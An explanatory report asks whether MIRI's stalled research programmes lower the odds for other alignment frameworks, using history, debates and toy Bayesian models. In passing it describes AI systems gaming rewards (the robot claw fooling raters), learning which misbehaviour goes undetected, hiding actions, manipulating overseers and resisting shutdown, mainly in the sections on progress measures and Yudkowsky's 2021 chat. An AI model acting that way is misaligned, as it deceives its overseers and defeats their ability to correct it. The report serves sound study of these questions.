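# Does slow progress in one alignment research framework count against the others?

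## What are the frameworks, and what is the disputed inference?

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers work on it within several frameworks, which are research approaches that each have their own statement of the problem, methods and standard of success. Two of them are central to a long-running argument. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what an agent is and how one could specify its goals and reasoning. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AI built with roughly current machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

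For years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main center of agent foundations research. When its researchers reported slow progress, some people concluded that the whole alignment problem was close to hopeless, others that effort should move to prosaic work, and others that very little followed. The disputed step is a cross-framework inference, from slow progress in one framework to lower odds of success for another.

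### What alignment asks for

Nate Soares of MIRI explained the difficulty in his talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full. The room floods because Mickey's instruction left out nearly everything else he cared about, not because the broom is malicious.

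A machine learning system can be rewarded for behaviour its designers didn't want. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a 2017 case in which researchers wanted a robot claw to grab a ball. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training in which the system receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned it. People watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like a grasp. The claw ended up between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the ball.

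An early prosaic agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), puts the problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" Alignment in this sense does not include containment. An operator who keeps a system with conflicting goals locked in a secure box has contained it but not aligned it.

### Agent foundations

Nobody knows in detail how a very capable future AI system will work. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* gives this as the reason to develop basic concepts and theory first, in the hope that engineers can later apply them to any design. The agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein drew up in 2014, has three parts. The longest concerns reliable agents: how an agent should model the world, what makes a decision the right one, how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims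 not yet proved or refuted, and how a self-improving agent can keep its reasoning trustworthy. The other two concern designs that tolerate their makers' errors and the specification of values. MIRI gave the overview paper its current title in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting on machine-learning systems, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

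The best-known product of this framework is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of what it knows, so it can't describe a mathematician who is 60% sure of a conjecture. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a stock market to model this kind of uncertainty. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so 50% means 50 cents. Very roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy can earn unbounded profits from it over time while risking only a finite amount and running in polynomial time (time that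 grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size).

Suppose a simple program can generate a series of true sentences, each of which is proved some time after trading in it begins. If the reasoner priced every new sentence at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and then buy a share in the next sentence. The trader would never risk more than 50 cents, and its winnings would grow without limit. This condition rules that out, so a logical inductor must eventually price new sentences in the series close to a dollar, often long before they are proved.

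*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account, contains proofs of this and many other properties. The prices settle on sensible frequencies when the truth of a series of sentences looks random. A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

### Prosaic alignment, and a third line of work

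Paul Christiano introduced the word "prosaic" in 2016 to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. AGI is AI that can do the ordinary range of human cognitive work. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than one in ten and argued that alignment research on it could begin immediately.

Christiano argued in part that waiting to learn more about future systems has limited value. In the worst case, the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of the future system, but a researcher can still guess the likeliest version of that detail. If that version has a probability of one in four, a quarter of such guesses are right, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of four at most. Christiano did not claim to have a method. He thought no existing proposal was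 developed enough for anyone to code, and he acknowledged that some researchers, especially at MIRI, considered the task probably infeasible.

The standard example of prosaic work today is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge samples of a model's output. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions are used as the reward when the first model is trained further. Ngo and colleagues call the technique the cornerstone of aligning the leading models of their time. They also list its failures, including the claw and the fact that language models trained this way often produce text that the reward model scores very highly and human raters score badly.

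Many people now do this kind of work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" adjust models by optimising their output. The figure is rough. The survey's compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader from one of the groups covered reported that three of the works listed for that group do not exist.

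Interpretability is a third line of research, which studies a model's internal workings and not only its outputs. In its most ambitious form, researchers break a network into interacting components, describe what each computes, and check the description by intervening on the component and observing what changes. Whether this counts as a separate framework depends on who is classifying the research. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a literature survey by Kirchner and colleagues, which found five clusters. Agent foundations falls in a cluster of foundational work, while interpretability shares one with the alignment of language models. This report treats interpretability separately because it has a different standard of success.

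### Four conclusions that people run together

Suppose that framework A stalls. People draw at least four conclusions from this, and in conversation they slide easily from one to another:

- A will not succeed in time.
- A is the wrong approach.
- The problem itself is hard.
- Every framework will fail.

Suppose a village needs drinking water before summer. One crew has been digging a well on the hill since February, and by April it has a dry hole 30 metres deep. It will probably not strike water in time. That doesn't make the hill the wrong place to dig, since the water may lie at 40 metres, and two people with one shovel could not have reached it by June. To judge the hill the wrong place, one has to know something about the alternatives, for instance that the valley floor has water at five metres. But in that case water is easy to get, and the dry hole is not evidence about how hard the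 job is. Even if water is hard to get all around the village, a crew laying pipe from the lake may still finish by summer if it is large enough and started early enough. And if the village pays none of the crews, they can all fail even when the job is easy.

If every alignment framework fails, then any particular framework fails too. Inferring from one framework's slow progress that another will fail requires a further premise, which the slow progress alone does not supply. An obstacle that every framework must overcome would give a reason to doubt the others, but an obstacle peculiar to one framework would not. How far a suspected shared obstacle should change the odds is a question about probabilities that needs a separate model.

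MIRI once relied on something like the granite case in its planning. In describing its machine-learning agenda, MIRI wrote that pursuing several research directions at once serves as a hedge in case some of the problems prove unsolvable in practice. This hedge is useful only if the other directions could still succeed after one fails. MIRI also hoped to reuse ideas that worked on one problem for others, so it expected the problems to be somewhat connected.

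The four conclusions matter because they call for different responses. If A is just behind schedule, adding people might help it succeed. If A is the wrong approach, its researchers should move to another one. If the problem is hard, that is a reason to start early and spend more on every promising framework. Someone who expects all the frameworks to fail will instead hope that the dangerous systems are not built at all.

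### Ngo's two debates

In 2021, researchers publicly debated the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. One participant asked the others to distinguish "impossible", which describes the problem, from "doomed", which also covers whether people will solve it before somebody builds AGI, a partly social question.

Richard Ngo drew a different distinction in the same exchange, between how hard the alignment problem is and how powerful prosaic techniques are. He was answering Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had compared MIRI to imaginary founders of cancer research. These founders decide that no experiment on cells can ever cure cancer, look for the cure in very abstract mathematics, find the mathematics too hard, and announce that cancer is incurable. (Shimi admitted that this was a bit of a straw man.) Ngo replied that the comparison conflated the two debates. He thought that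 most of the disagreement was about the difficulty of the problem, so he changed the analogy. In his version, Yudkowsky is worried about ageing, and a crowd of people say they agree with him and propose to cure cancer with radiotherapy. He tells them that their work does not address ageing, which will kill everyone unless somebody makes a large theoretical breakthrough.

How much one framework's results tell us about another depends on which analogy fits. In Shimi's version, everyone is treating the same disease, so a success with cells is progress on the problem the mathematicians failed to solve, and their failure is mostly evidence against their method. In Ngo's version, radiotherapy can improve every year without any progress on ageing. Prosaic successes would then be weak evidence against Yudkowsky, and a stall in the theory would be very bad news, because hardly anyone else would be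 working on the problem that matters.

Shimi answered that he felt there was more disagreement about the techniques than about the difficulty. He pointed out that people who study ageing use fairly prosaic methods themselves. He thought Christiano and Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI, were working on the core problems while basing much of their thinking on current machine learning, and he wondered whether the quarrel was partly about how much the word "prosaic" covers. The reply to him included a proposal to measure the disagreement by asking people how large the existential risk from AI would be if nobody did any further alignment research. Widely scattered answers would show that people disagree about difficulty. Ngo and Shimi have only impressions of where the disagreement lies, and to settle the point between them, one would also have to ask how far another ten years of prosaic work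 would lower each person's estimate, and compare the spread.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* gives a rough indication of whether current work aims at what Yudkowsky's side regards as the core problems. It takes a list of difficulties that one school of thought treats as central and counts the research agendas that address each. Twenty-four address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address corrigibility, the property of a system that accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. The claim that the field ignores the core problems altogether therefore looks overstated, although the attention is uneven, and an agenda can name a problem as its target without making progress on it.

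### What each framework counts as progress

People have to agree that a framework has stalled before they can infer anything from the stall, and the frameworks define progress differently. In agent foundations, progress means making a vague question precise and proving a theorem about it. In July 2016, MIRI announced "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" in *New paper* (2016), almost certainly referring to logical induction, which it published that September. The description was fair by the framework's own standard. The result did not change the behaviour of any AI system, and nobody had expected it to.

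Prosaic researchers mostly measure progress by changes in what trained models do, such as whether raters prefer the new model's answers or whether it misbehaves less often in tests. Results come quickly and other people can check them. But as the claw example showed, the measured score can rise while the intended goal goes unmet. Ngo and colleagues expect this to get worse as systems learn more about their own training. When supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, the system may become better behaved, or it may only learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and the two look alike from outside. Christiano's own standard in 2016 was closer to a theorist's than to a test score. He said that any plausible approach that worked regardless of the unknown details would be a big accomplishment.

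Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as progress. Some want to reverse-engineer a network, and count as progress a verified account of how some part of it computes its result. The approach in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* gives up on a complete explanation. Its researchers use lightweight tools, such as probes that detect a concept in a model's internal activity, and judge them by whether they help with a concrete task like finding a hidden goal.

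Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same year of work made progress. A theorist may see no progress when raters' scores rise but no one understands why any better than before, and an engineer may see none in a theorem that no one can implement.

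## What did MIRI report, and what was concluded from it?

MIRI (2020) reported that a research programme it had begun three years earlier had "largely failed". The programme, most of which MIRI never published, was separate from agent foundations, though readers who know MIRI mainly for agent foundations are likely to assume the report was about that work. MIRI continued its agent foundations research until 2024, when it closed the team while shifting its focus to policy.

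### Two research programmes

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

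In 2017 MIRI's leaders shifted their main effort to new research directions that involved more engineering. They looked for new low-level foundations for optimisation and for parts of cognition that people could inspect, and they ran experiments on particular alignment problems. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said he was most excited about trying to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, by repeatedly making small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI was trying to replace this method, which prosaic alignment takes more or less as given.

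MIRI kept most of this work private because it feared speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems. In December 2019 it said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

MIRI also continued its agent foundations research. In the same update that announced the failure, it named two pieces of theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of 2020. The usual model of an agent starts with a separate agent and environment, connected by a fixed channel for observations and actions. In Garrabrant's theory, the boundary between them depends on how one chooses to divide a physical situation. Infra-Bayesianism models a reasoner when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis it can consider. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI that year, published a review of eleven prosaic alignment proposals.

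MIRI chose these highlights itself, so they don't show that agent foundations was progressing as planned. It ended the update by admitting broader disappointment with its recent progress towards understanding how to align AGI-level systems. But it applied the words "largely failed" only to the 2017 programme.

### What Soares said had failed, and why

Soares used "failure" to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it. He was unsure of the cause, but said that MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed.

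These possible causes have different implications for other frameworks. If MIRI executed the project badly, a better team might succeed with the same idea, and the failure would not count against other frameworks. A flaw in the theory would count against the 2017 programme and anything else built on that theory. Only the difficulty of the domain might count against every framework, but "the domain" could mean either alignment itself or inventing a practical rival to gradient descent, which would be very hard even if alignment were easy. Soares did not say how likely he thought each cause was, and outsiders can't judge because most of the work is private. Paul Christiano has objected that MIRI's effort was too small to show much.

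The team gave up partly because of time pressure. Soares wrote that it was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard he and his colleagues thought alignment was. If a project needs another 30 years at its present pace and AGI is 15 years away, its leaders should switch to something that has a chance of being finished, even if they are sure the theory is right. If AGI is 60 years away, the same results at the same pace are a reason to carry on. So "too slow" was partly a judgment about when AGI would arrive. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median answer was nine years and the mean 14.6. Soares's judgment also assumed a level of difficulty for alignment, so he can't have learned that difficulty from the result.

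Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI was considering whether to house a range of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry the old ideas forward in another form.

Soares then wrote that MIRI's research leaders were still "quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals" they had seen, and that losing hope in their own project had not reduced that pessimism. This countered the inference that the popular approaches must look better if MIRI's has failed. He did not say that the failure made them look worse, only that MIRI's opinion of them was already low and had not changed.

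### Yudkowsky's verdict on the whole field

Yudkowsky explained that low opinion much more fully in early September 2021, when he answered questions in a private chat with invited people, most of whom stayed anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

When one participant asked how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth, he answered, "Very grim". He thought nearly everyone was failing to engage with the hard central problems and doing work that would predictably be useless for a superintelligent system. He partly blamed incentives, saying that people like projects they know will succeed and produce a publishable paper, which he thought rules out real research from the start. He made a few exceptions. He thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the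 few people trying to have any, and that with ten more like him "something might go right". He also thought Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, was on a path to something important but would get far too little done, far too late.

Yudkowsky gave his technical reasons over the rest of the conversation, and the main one was about training. Developers can safely train a system only on tasks where a bad output does little harm and a person can recognise it as bad, but the system later has to work on tasks where neither is true. Yudkowsky expected its general abilities to carry over to those tasks much better than the corrections made in training. He imagined training a young AI to believe that 2+2=5 in certain special contexts and then making it far more capable. It would probably notice that the rest of arithmetic implies 4 and drop the false belief. In the same way, developers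 might train a system out of every kind of manipulation they can detect, but it would still be able to model people and plan around them. With more capability, it would find kinds of manipulation that the developers can't detect, and they couldn't correct an output that had already killed them.

A participant doubted that a system that seemed to follow human wishes would suddenly stop doing so at some level of power, and expected signs beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that hiding its actions is also a useful strategy for a system, and that a smart enough one would discover that strategy.

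Another participant proposed that people, with help from weaker AI systems, could check a powerful system's arguments and proofs. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could write arguments that fool its checkers, so they would need some reason to trust it before reading any. The participant said this misunderstood the plan, which was to start with tasks people know how to check and gradually automate harder ones, rather than start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought somebody would end the world with code stolen from a less careful project while the careful route still needed decades of ordinary research to pay off.

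Steve Omohundro, one of the few participants who gave their names, was much more hopeful. He wanted developers to deploy only systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, and noted that an early AI theorem prover could already prove 56% of the theorems in a large formal library. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would prove about an AI system. He said one can prove a bound on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, but those errors were not the danger, and he saw no way to get from there to a claim about what the system is trying to do. Omohundro thought that one could formalise limits on physical behaviour, such as a robot butler staying on the premises, and that AI could do most of the useful things people want from it well within such limits.

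Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The point about training is a claim about how deep learning generalises. Experiments can support or undermine it, although in 2021 none could settle it for systems that did not yet exist. The remark about incentives is an impression of other people's motives. The overall verdict depends heavily on how much time is left. When a participant complained that Yudkowsky undervalued small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky said he suspected the real difference was that the participant expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier.

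### Did MIRI argue from its own failure to everyone's?

Yudkowsky never cited the failure of MIRI's 2017 programme in the chat as a reason to expect others to fail. His reasons concern gradient descent, human oversight and the speed of the competition, and he could have given all of them even if MIRI had never attempted the programme.

Two of his remarks have some bearing on other frameworks. He asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment research when he wasn't sure what to try himself. That is at most weak evidence against their approaches, because one researcher can be stuck where another is not. He also said that, as far as he knew, every attempt to solve the shutdown problem, a formal test case for corrigibility, had failed. This is a better kind of evidence than MIRI's failure with its own programme, because researchers working in other frameworks also want corrigibility,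 but it concerns only one problem.

In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a strategy that discussed MIRI's limited progress as part of an assessment of the whole field. He considered the situation dire mainly because humanity's technical understanding was poor. Little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and he thought that most of the field was either working on side issues or assuming the core difficulties away.

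The texts are consistent with MIRI's leaders having been pessimistic about alignment research in general, making an exception for their own programme, and then dropping that exception after the setback. This is a simpler explanation than that they generalised from their own failure to other people's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had given their own work a 10% chance of success and everything else combined 2%. After the setback, they lower the first figure to 1% and leave the second at 2%. Their total estimate falls from about 12% to about 3%, although they haven't changed their minds about anyone else. An outsider could easily mistake this for concluding that everyone else will fail because MIRI did.

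None of this shows that the 2% is correct. The failure arguably should have made MIRI's leaders less sure of it. If the 2017 programme failed because of a flawed theory, and the same theory had shaped their view of which problems are central, then they also had reason to re-examine their criticism of other people's work. It is hard to tell from what MIRI has published whether it was the same theory.

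### Bensinger's answer

In 2022 a reader asked what the lesson was for other researchers, since Yudkowsky seemed to expect most approaches other than MIRI's to fail as well. The reader presumed it wasn't that they should give up or all go to work for MIRI.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, began by quoting Yudkowsky, who had answered "I don't know" in the chat when asked how he would reassign researchers. Yudkowsky had gone on to talk about preparing for a miracle. Bensinger explained that "miracle" here means a pleasant surprise that breaks one's model of the situation, and does not imply a negligible probability.

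He then gave his own recommendations. People could try to think more clearly, help machine learning researchers understand the situation, work through major disagreements, and try to solve alignment, preferably by novel approaches. He thought the biggest obstacle was that current methods produce models that are very hard to understand, so most of the valuable work was in understanding those models better or finding techniques that yield more understandable ones. People could also build teams now that would be ready to exploit a breakthrough, such as a group highly skilled at machine learning experiments, or recruit physicists in the hope of a fresh perspective. He wanted more people to try the problem themselves, even if they expected to fail at first. He still saw alignment as the most likely place for a crucial good surprise, and added that Yudkowsky might disagree.

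So at least one person at MIRI explicitly rejected the conclusion that other researchers should stop. The advice makes sense only if some framework might still work. It is also so broad that it's hard to say what it rules out, and it would be little help to a researcher choosing between two projects.

### The turn to policy

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky was doubtful about stirring up public fear of AI. He asked how much delay this would cause, perhaps three months or two years, and worried that officials would treat the fear as a reason to build AGI first. By January 2024, MIRI's first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

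Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also responded better than MIRI expected to arguments about extinction. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. Alignment research remained one of MIRI's priorities, though he expected it to rank below policy and communications.

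Two notes to the strategy show that opinions differed within MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. This is the closest anything in the record comes to the view that every framework will fail, and it attributes the problem to researchers' abilities, whatever framework they use. Another staff member disagreed with the new priorities and argued that research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium to long term.

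One reader agreed that people have to slow down AI development if they can't speed up alignment work. Another feared that MIRI would win little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) wrote that it began cutting back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, well before it turned to policy in 2023. During the December 2025 fundraiser, one MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee said that a separate, large,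 speculative research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

MIRI's total spending barely reflects any of this. According to MIRI (2025), its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ranged from $5.4 million (in 2022) to $7.7 million (in 2020), and it spent about $7.1 million in 2025. But the money now pays for other things. MIRI described two main teams, one for communications and one for governance, and only "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that covered most of its governance work. The fundraiser aimed for $6 million and raised $1.8 million from donors plus $1.6 million in matching funds.

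In 2026 MIRI is still trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and its *Research* page opens with technical work to support that aim, such as a proposed international agreement. Soares, now the institute's president, told the Brazilian magazine Exame in August that company safety teams are like alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but won't make the potion of immortality work. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, as the point when he gave up on the technical route after a decade. As a way out, he proposes that the United States and China track advanced chips as they would fissile material.

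### The opposite conclusion

Others concluded from the same history that the field should put its resources into prosaic alignment. One commenter in the online debate over Yudkowsky's pessimism argued that more than a decade of work on "provable alignment" had produced little clear progress, and that it was time to back a portfolio of serious prosaic approaches. The commenter theorized that this had not happened sooner because the first people to take the problem seriously happened to be highly abstract thinkers. On this account, they defined the field around their own way of thinking and put off people who thought differently, and the resulting consensus then sustained itself.

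The argument depends on this theory, because a stall in one framework does not by itself show that money would achieve more in another. If the pioneers had compared the options carefully and picked the best one, its failure would be bad news about the others. There is more room for hope if they picked it because it suited their temperament, since nobody had tested the rest. The commenter offered this history as a personal impression, without evidence. "Provable alignment" is also a loose name for MIRI's work. It better fits Omohundro's plan, which Yudkowsky had argued against.

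Someone replied that it was "ludicrous" to say that little progress had been made. They said MIRI's work had been groundbreaking and had helped with the questions that prosaic researchers were now trying to answer. If that is right, the theory was worth funding even if nobody completes it, but they gave no example of a prosaic project that had used it.

The defender also conceded that a solution to provable alignment was decades off, if one was possible at all. For anyone who expects AGI in about nine years, as the median MIRI researcher did in 2023, that is too late, however good the work has been. On that timetable, the two commenters disagree about how much credit past work deserves, but hardly at all about what to fund next. The defender agreed that prosaic work should get the resources, and objected only that the advice came several years late, because most alignment research was already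 prosaic.

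## When does failure in one framework lower the odds for another?

Framework A's failure lowers the odds for framework B only if two conditions hold: A and B share some difficulty, and A had a good chance of succeeding if that difficulty was small. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each condition matters.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. One starts with a prior, the probability one gives a claim before seeing the evidence. One then multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of one, so it should leave the probability unchanged.

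### Two worlds and two frameworks

Suppose the alignment problem is either tractable, meaning that further work would produce a good deal of progress, or hard, and that someone gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that framework B would succeed with probability 0.6 if the problem is tractable and 0.05 if it is hard. Its overall probability of success is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325.

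Suppose framework A tries first and fails, but its attempt was weak, with a 0.2 chance of success if the problem is tractable and 0.02 if it is hard. The probability of failure was then 0.8 if the problem is tractable and 0.98 if it is hard, so A was likely to fail either way. The likelihood ratio in favour of "hard" is 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2. This raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 55% and lowers B's chance of success to about 29.7%.

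If the attempt was instead strong, with a 0.9 chance of success in the tractable world and still 0.02 in the hard one, failure is 9.8 times as likely in the hard world (0.98/0.1). The probability of "hard" then rises to 91%, and B's chance of success falls to about 10.1%.

A's failure lowered B's chance of success by less than three percentage points in one case and more than 22 in the other. The only input that differed was A's chance of success in a tractable world. A's chance in the hard world matters much less. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.1 in the strong case would leave B's chance at 10.5%.

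The other condition is shared difficulty, which the model represents as the gap between B's chance of success in the tractable world (0.6) and in the hard world (0.05). If the gap is small, whatever makes the problem hard for A isn't much of an obstacle for B. The table varies the gap while keeping B's starting chance at 32.5%.

| B's chance if the problem is tractable / hard | Before A tries | After A's weak attempt fails | After A's strong attempt fails |
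|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.05 | 32.5% | 29.7% | 10.1% |
| 0.4 / 0.25 | 32.5% | 31.7% | 26.4% |
| 0.325 / 0.325 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

B's chance of success falls sharply in only one cell. To argue from A's failure to B's, one needs both a strong attempt at A and a large shared difficulty, and evidence for one doesn't make up for the absence of the other. Even with both, B's chance can't drop below 5% with these numbers, because that is its chance if the world is certainly hard.

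Whether an attempt counts as strong depends on when one judges it. A sound programme that needs 30 years is very unlikely to have succeeded after three, so an observer in year three should treat it as a weak attempt, however good its researchers are. Christiano's complaint that MIRI's effort was too small to show much is a claim about how strong the attempt was.

The size of the drop also depends on the prior. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the problem is tractable gives B a 54.5% chance, which a strong failure by A cuts to 31.3%. Someone who starts at 10% gives B a 10.5% chance and ends at 5.6%, a drop of only five points, partly because the estimate was already low. MIRI's leaders are roughly in this second position, and their low opinion of other people's proposals did not change after their own setback.

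### Which difficulties do real techniques share?

Although nobody can look up the gap between B's two chances, we can ask which obstacles two techniques share. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this by comparing seven alignment techniques across seven conditions under which a technique might fail. It considers developers who combine several safety techniques in the hope that one works when another fails. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together one time in ten, so using ten is no safer than using one.

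Dung and Mai's table shows clusters of techniques with similar weak points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shares nearly all of its weak points with two relatives, one in which an AI system gives the feedback and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three depend, for example, on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, also depends on this, but representation engineering, which finds and alters a concept inside the network, does not. If reinforcement learning from human feedback stalled because people could no longer judge the answers, the odds for debate would fall too but, by Dung and Mai's analysis, the odds for representation engineering would not change.

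Six of the seven techniques could fail if systems generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways, for instance by behaving well only in situations that resemble training. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than its competitors, so companies might not use it.

So the reason for A's failure matters, as well as the failure itself. But the table gives no probabilities, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They also ask whether a finished technique would keep a system safe, not whether research on it will advance. None of the seven techniques belongs to agent foundations, so the table doesn't show how much MIRI's work had in common with prosaic work.

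### When A's failure helps B

In the two-world model, A's failure can never raise B's chances, because an observer can learn from it only that the problem is harder. The people who wanted to move money from MIRI's kind of work to prosaic alignment were thinking of a different case, in which one approach is right and the other wrong.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that only A's approach works, a 40% chance that only B's works, and a 20% chance that neither does. Suppose also that A stalls half the time when its approach is right, and always stalls otherwise. In 100 such cases, A stalls in 20 of the 40 where its approach is right, all 40 where B's is right, and all 20 where neither is. B's approach is right in 40 of those 80 stalls, so a stall by A raises the probability that B's is right from 40% to 50%.

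The probability that neither works also rises, from 20% to 25%, so the stall gives some support both to someone who wants to switch to B and to someone who fears that nothing will work. It doesn't favour either view over the other, because the stall was certain to happen if B works or if neither does. B therefore remains twice as likely as "neither". Only A loses probability, falling from 40% to 25%.

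Which model fits depends on whether the frameworks compete for the same place or face the same obstacle. Real cases probably involve some of each. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) presents a model in which an approach can be flawed and the problem can also be hard. A solver comes up with approaches, each of which is valid or flawed independently of the others. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Until an approach succeeds, the solver can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

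In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is as likely to be easy as hard. If Wu's unit of time is taken as a year, a valid approach needs six months on average when the problem is easy and a year when it is hard. After a solver has worked on one approach, A, for a little over a year without success, the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to about 60%, and the probability that A is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%.

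The solver switches to B and makes no progress for just as long. A's probability of being valid now goes back up, to about 43%, because B's failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would explain A's slow start. A's expected rate of success still falls slightly, since even a valid approach is now likely to take longer, but A looks better relative to a third, untested approach. The best policy is to split effort between A and B for a short while before thinking up the third. A solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never go back to an abandoned approach. If alignment is like this, researchers may have reason to return to an abandoned framework if its successor also stalls.

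In Wu's model, a very long failure can also be weaker evidence that the problem is hard than a shorter one. With the same numbers, the probability that the problem is hard peaks at 60% after about 1.1 years of fruitless work on A alone, then falls back to about 50% after five years. By then, a valid approach would almost certainly have solved even a hard problem, so A must be flawed, and the failure of a flawed approach is not evidence about how hard the problem is.

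That holds only if "hard" means slow. If it means that no approach can solve the problem, the probability of "hard" rises towards 80% and stays there. Two people can watch the same long stall and draw opposite conclusions if one thinks alignment might take decades and the other thinks it might be impossible. Wu's approaches are also interchangeable at the outset, unlike alignment frameworks.

### Explaining away

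A cake may fail to rise because the baking powder was stale or because the oven was too cold, so a flat cake makes both more likely. If the cook then finds that the oven was off, stale powder becomes much less likely, even though nobody has tested it. Statisticians call this explaining away. Once someone observes an effect that either of two independent causes could have produced, evidence for one cause counts against the other.

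A weak attempt and a hard problem can each explain A's failure, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. In the two-world model, suppose we initially think A's attempt is equally likely to have been weak or strong. A's failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 69%, and the probability that the attempt was weak from 50% to 62%. B's chance of success drops from 32.5% to 22.3%. If investigators then find that A's attempt was weak, B's chance recovers to 29.7%, but if they find that it was strong, B's chance falls to 10.1%.

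Defenders of a stalled framework can abuse this by blaming poor execution with no evidence except the failure itself. That counts the failure twice, because the rise to 62% already takes it into account. Separate evidence would include records of how many people worked on the attempt, for how long, and which parts of the plan they never tried. Critics who call an attempt strong also need such evidence, not just admiration for the people who made it.

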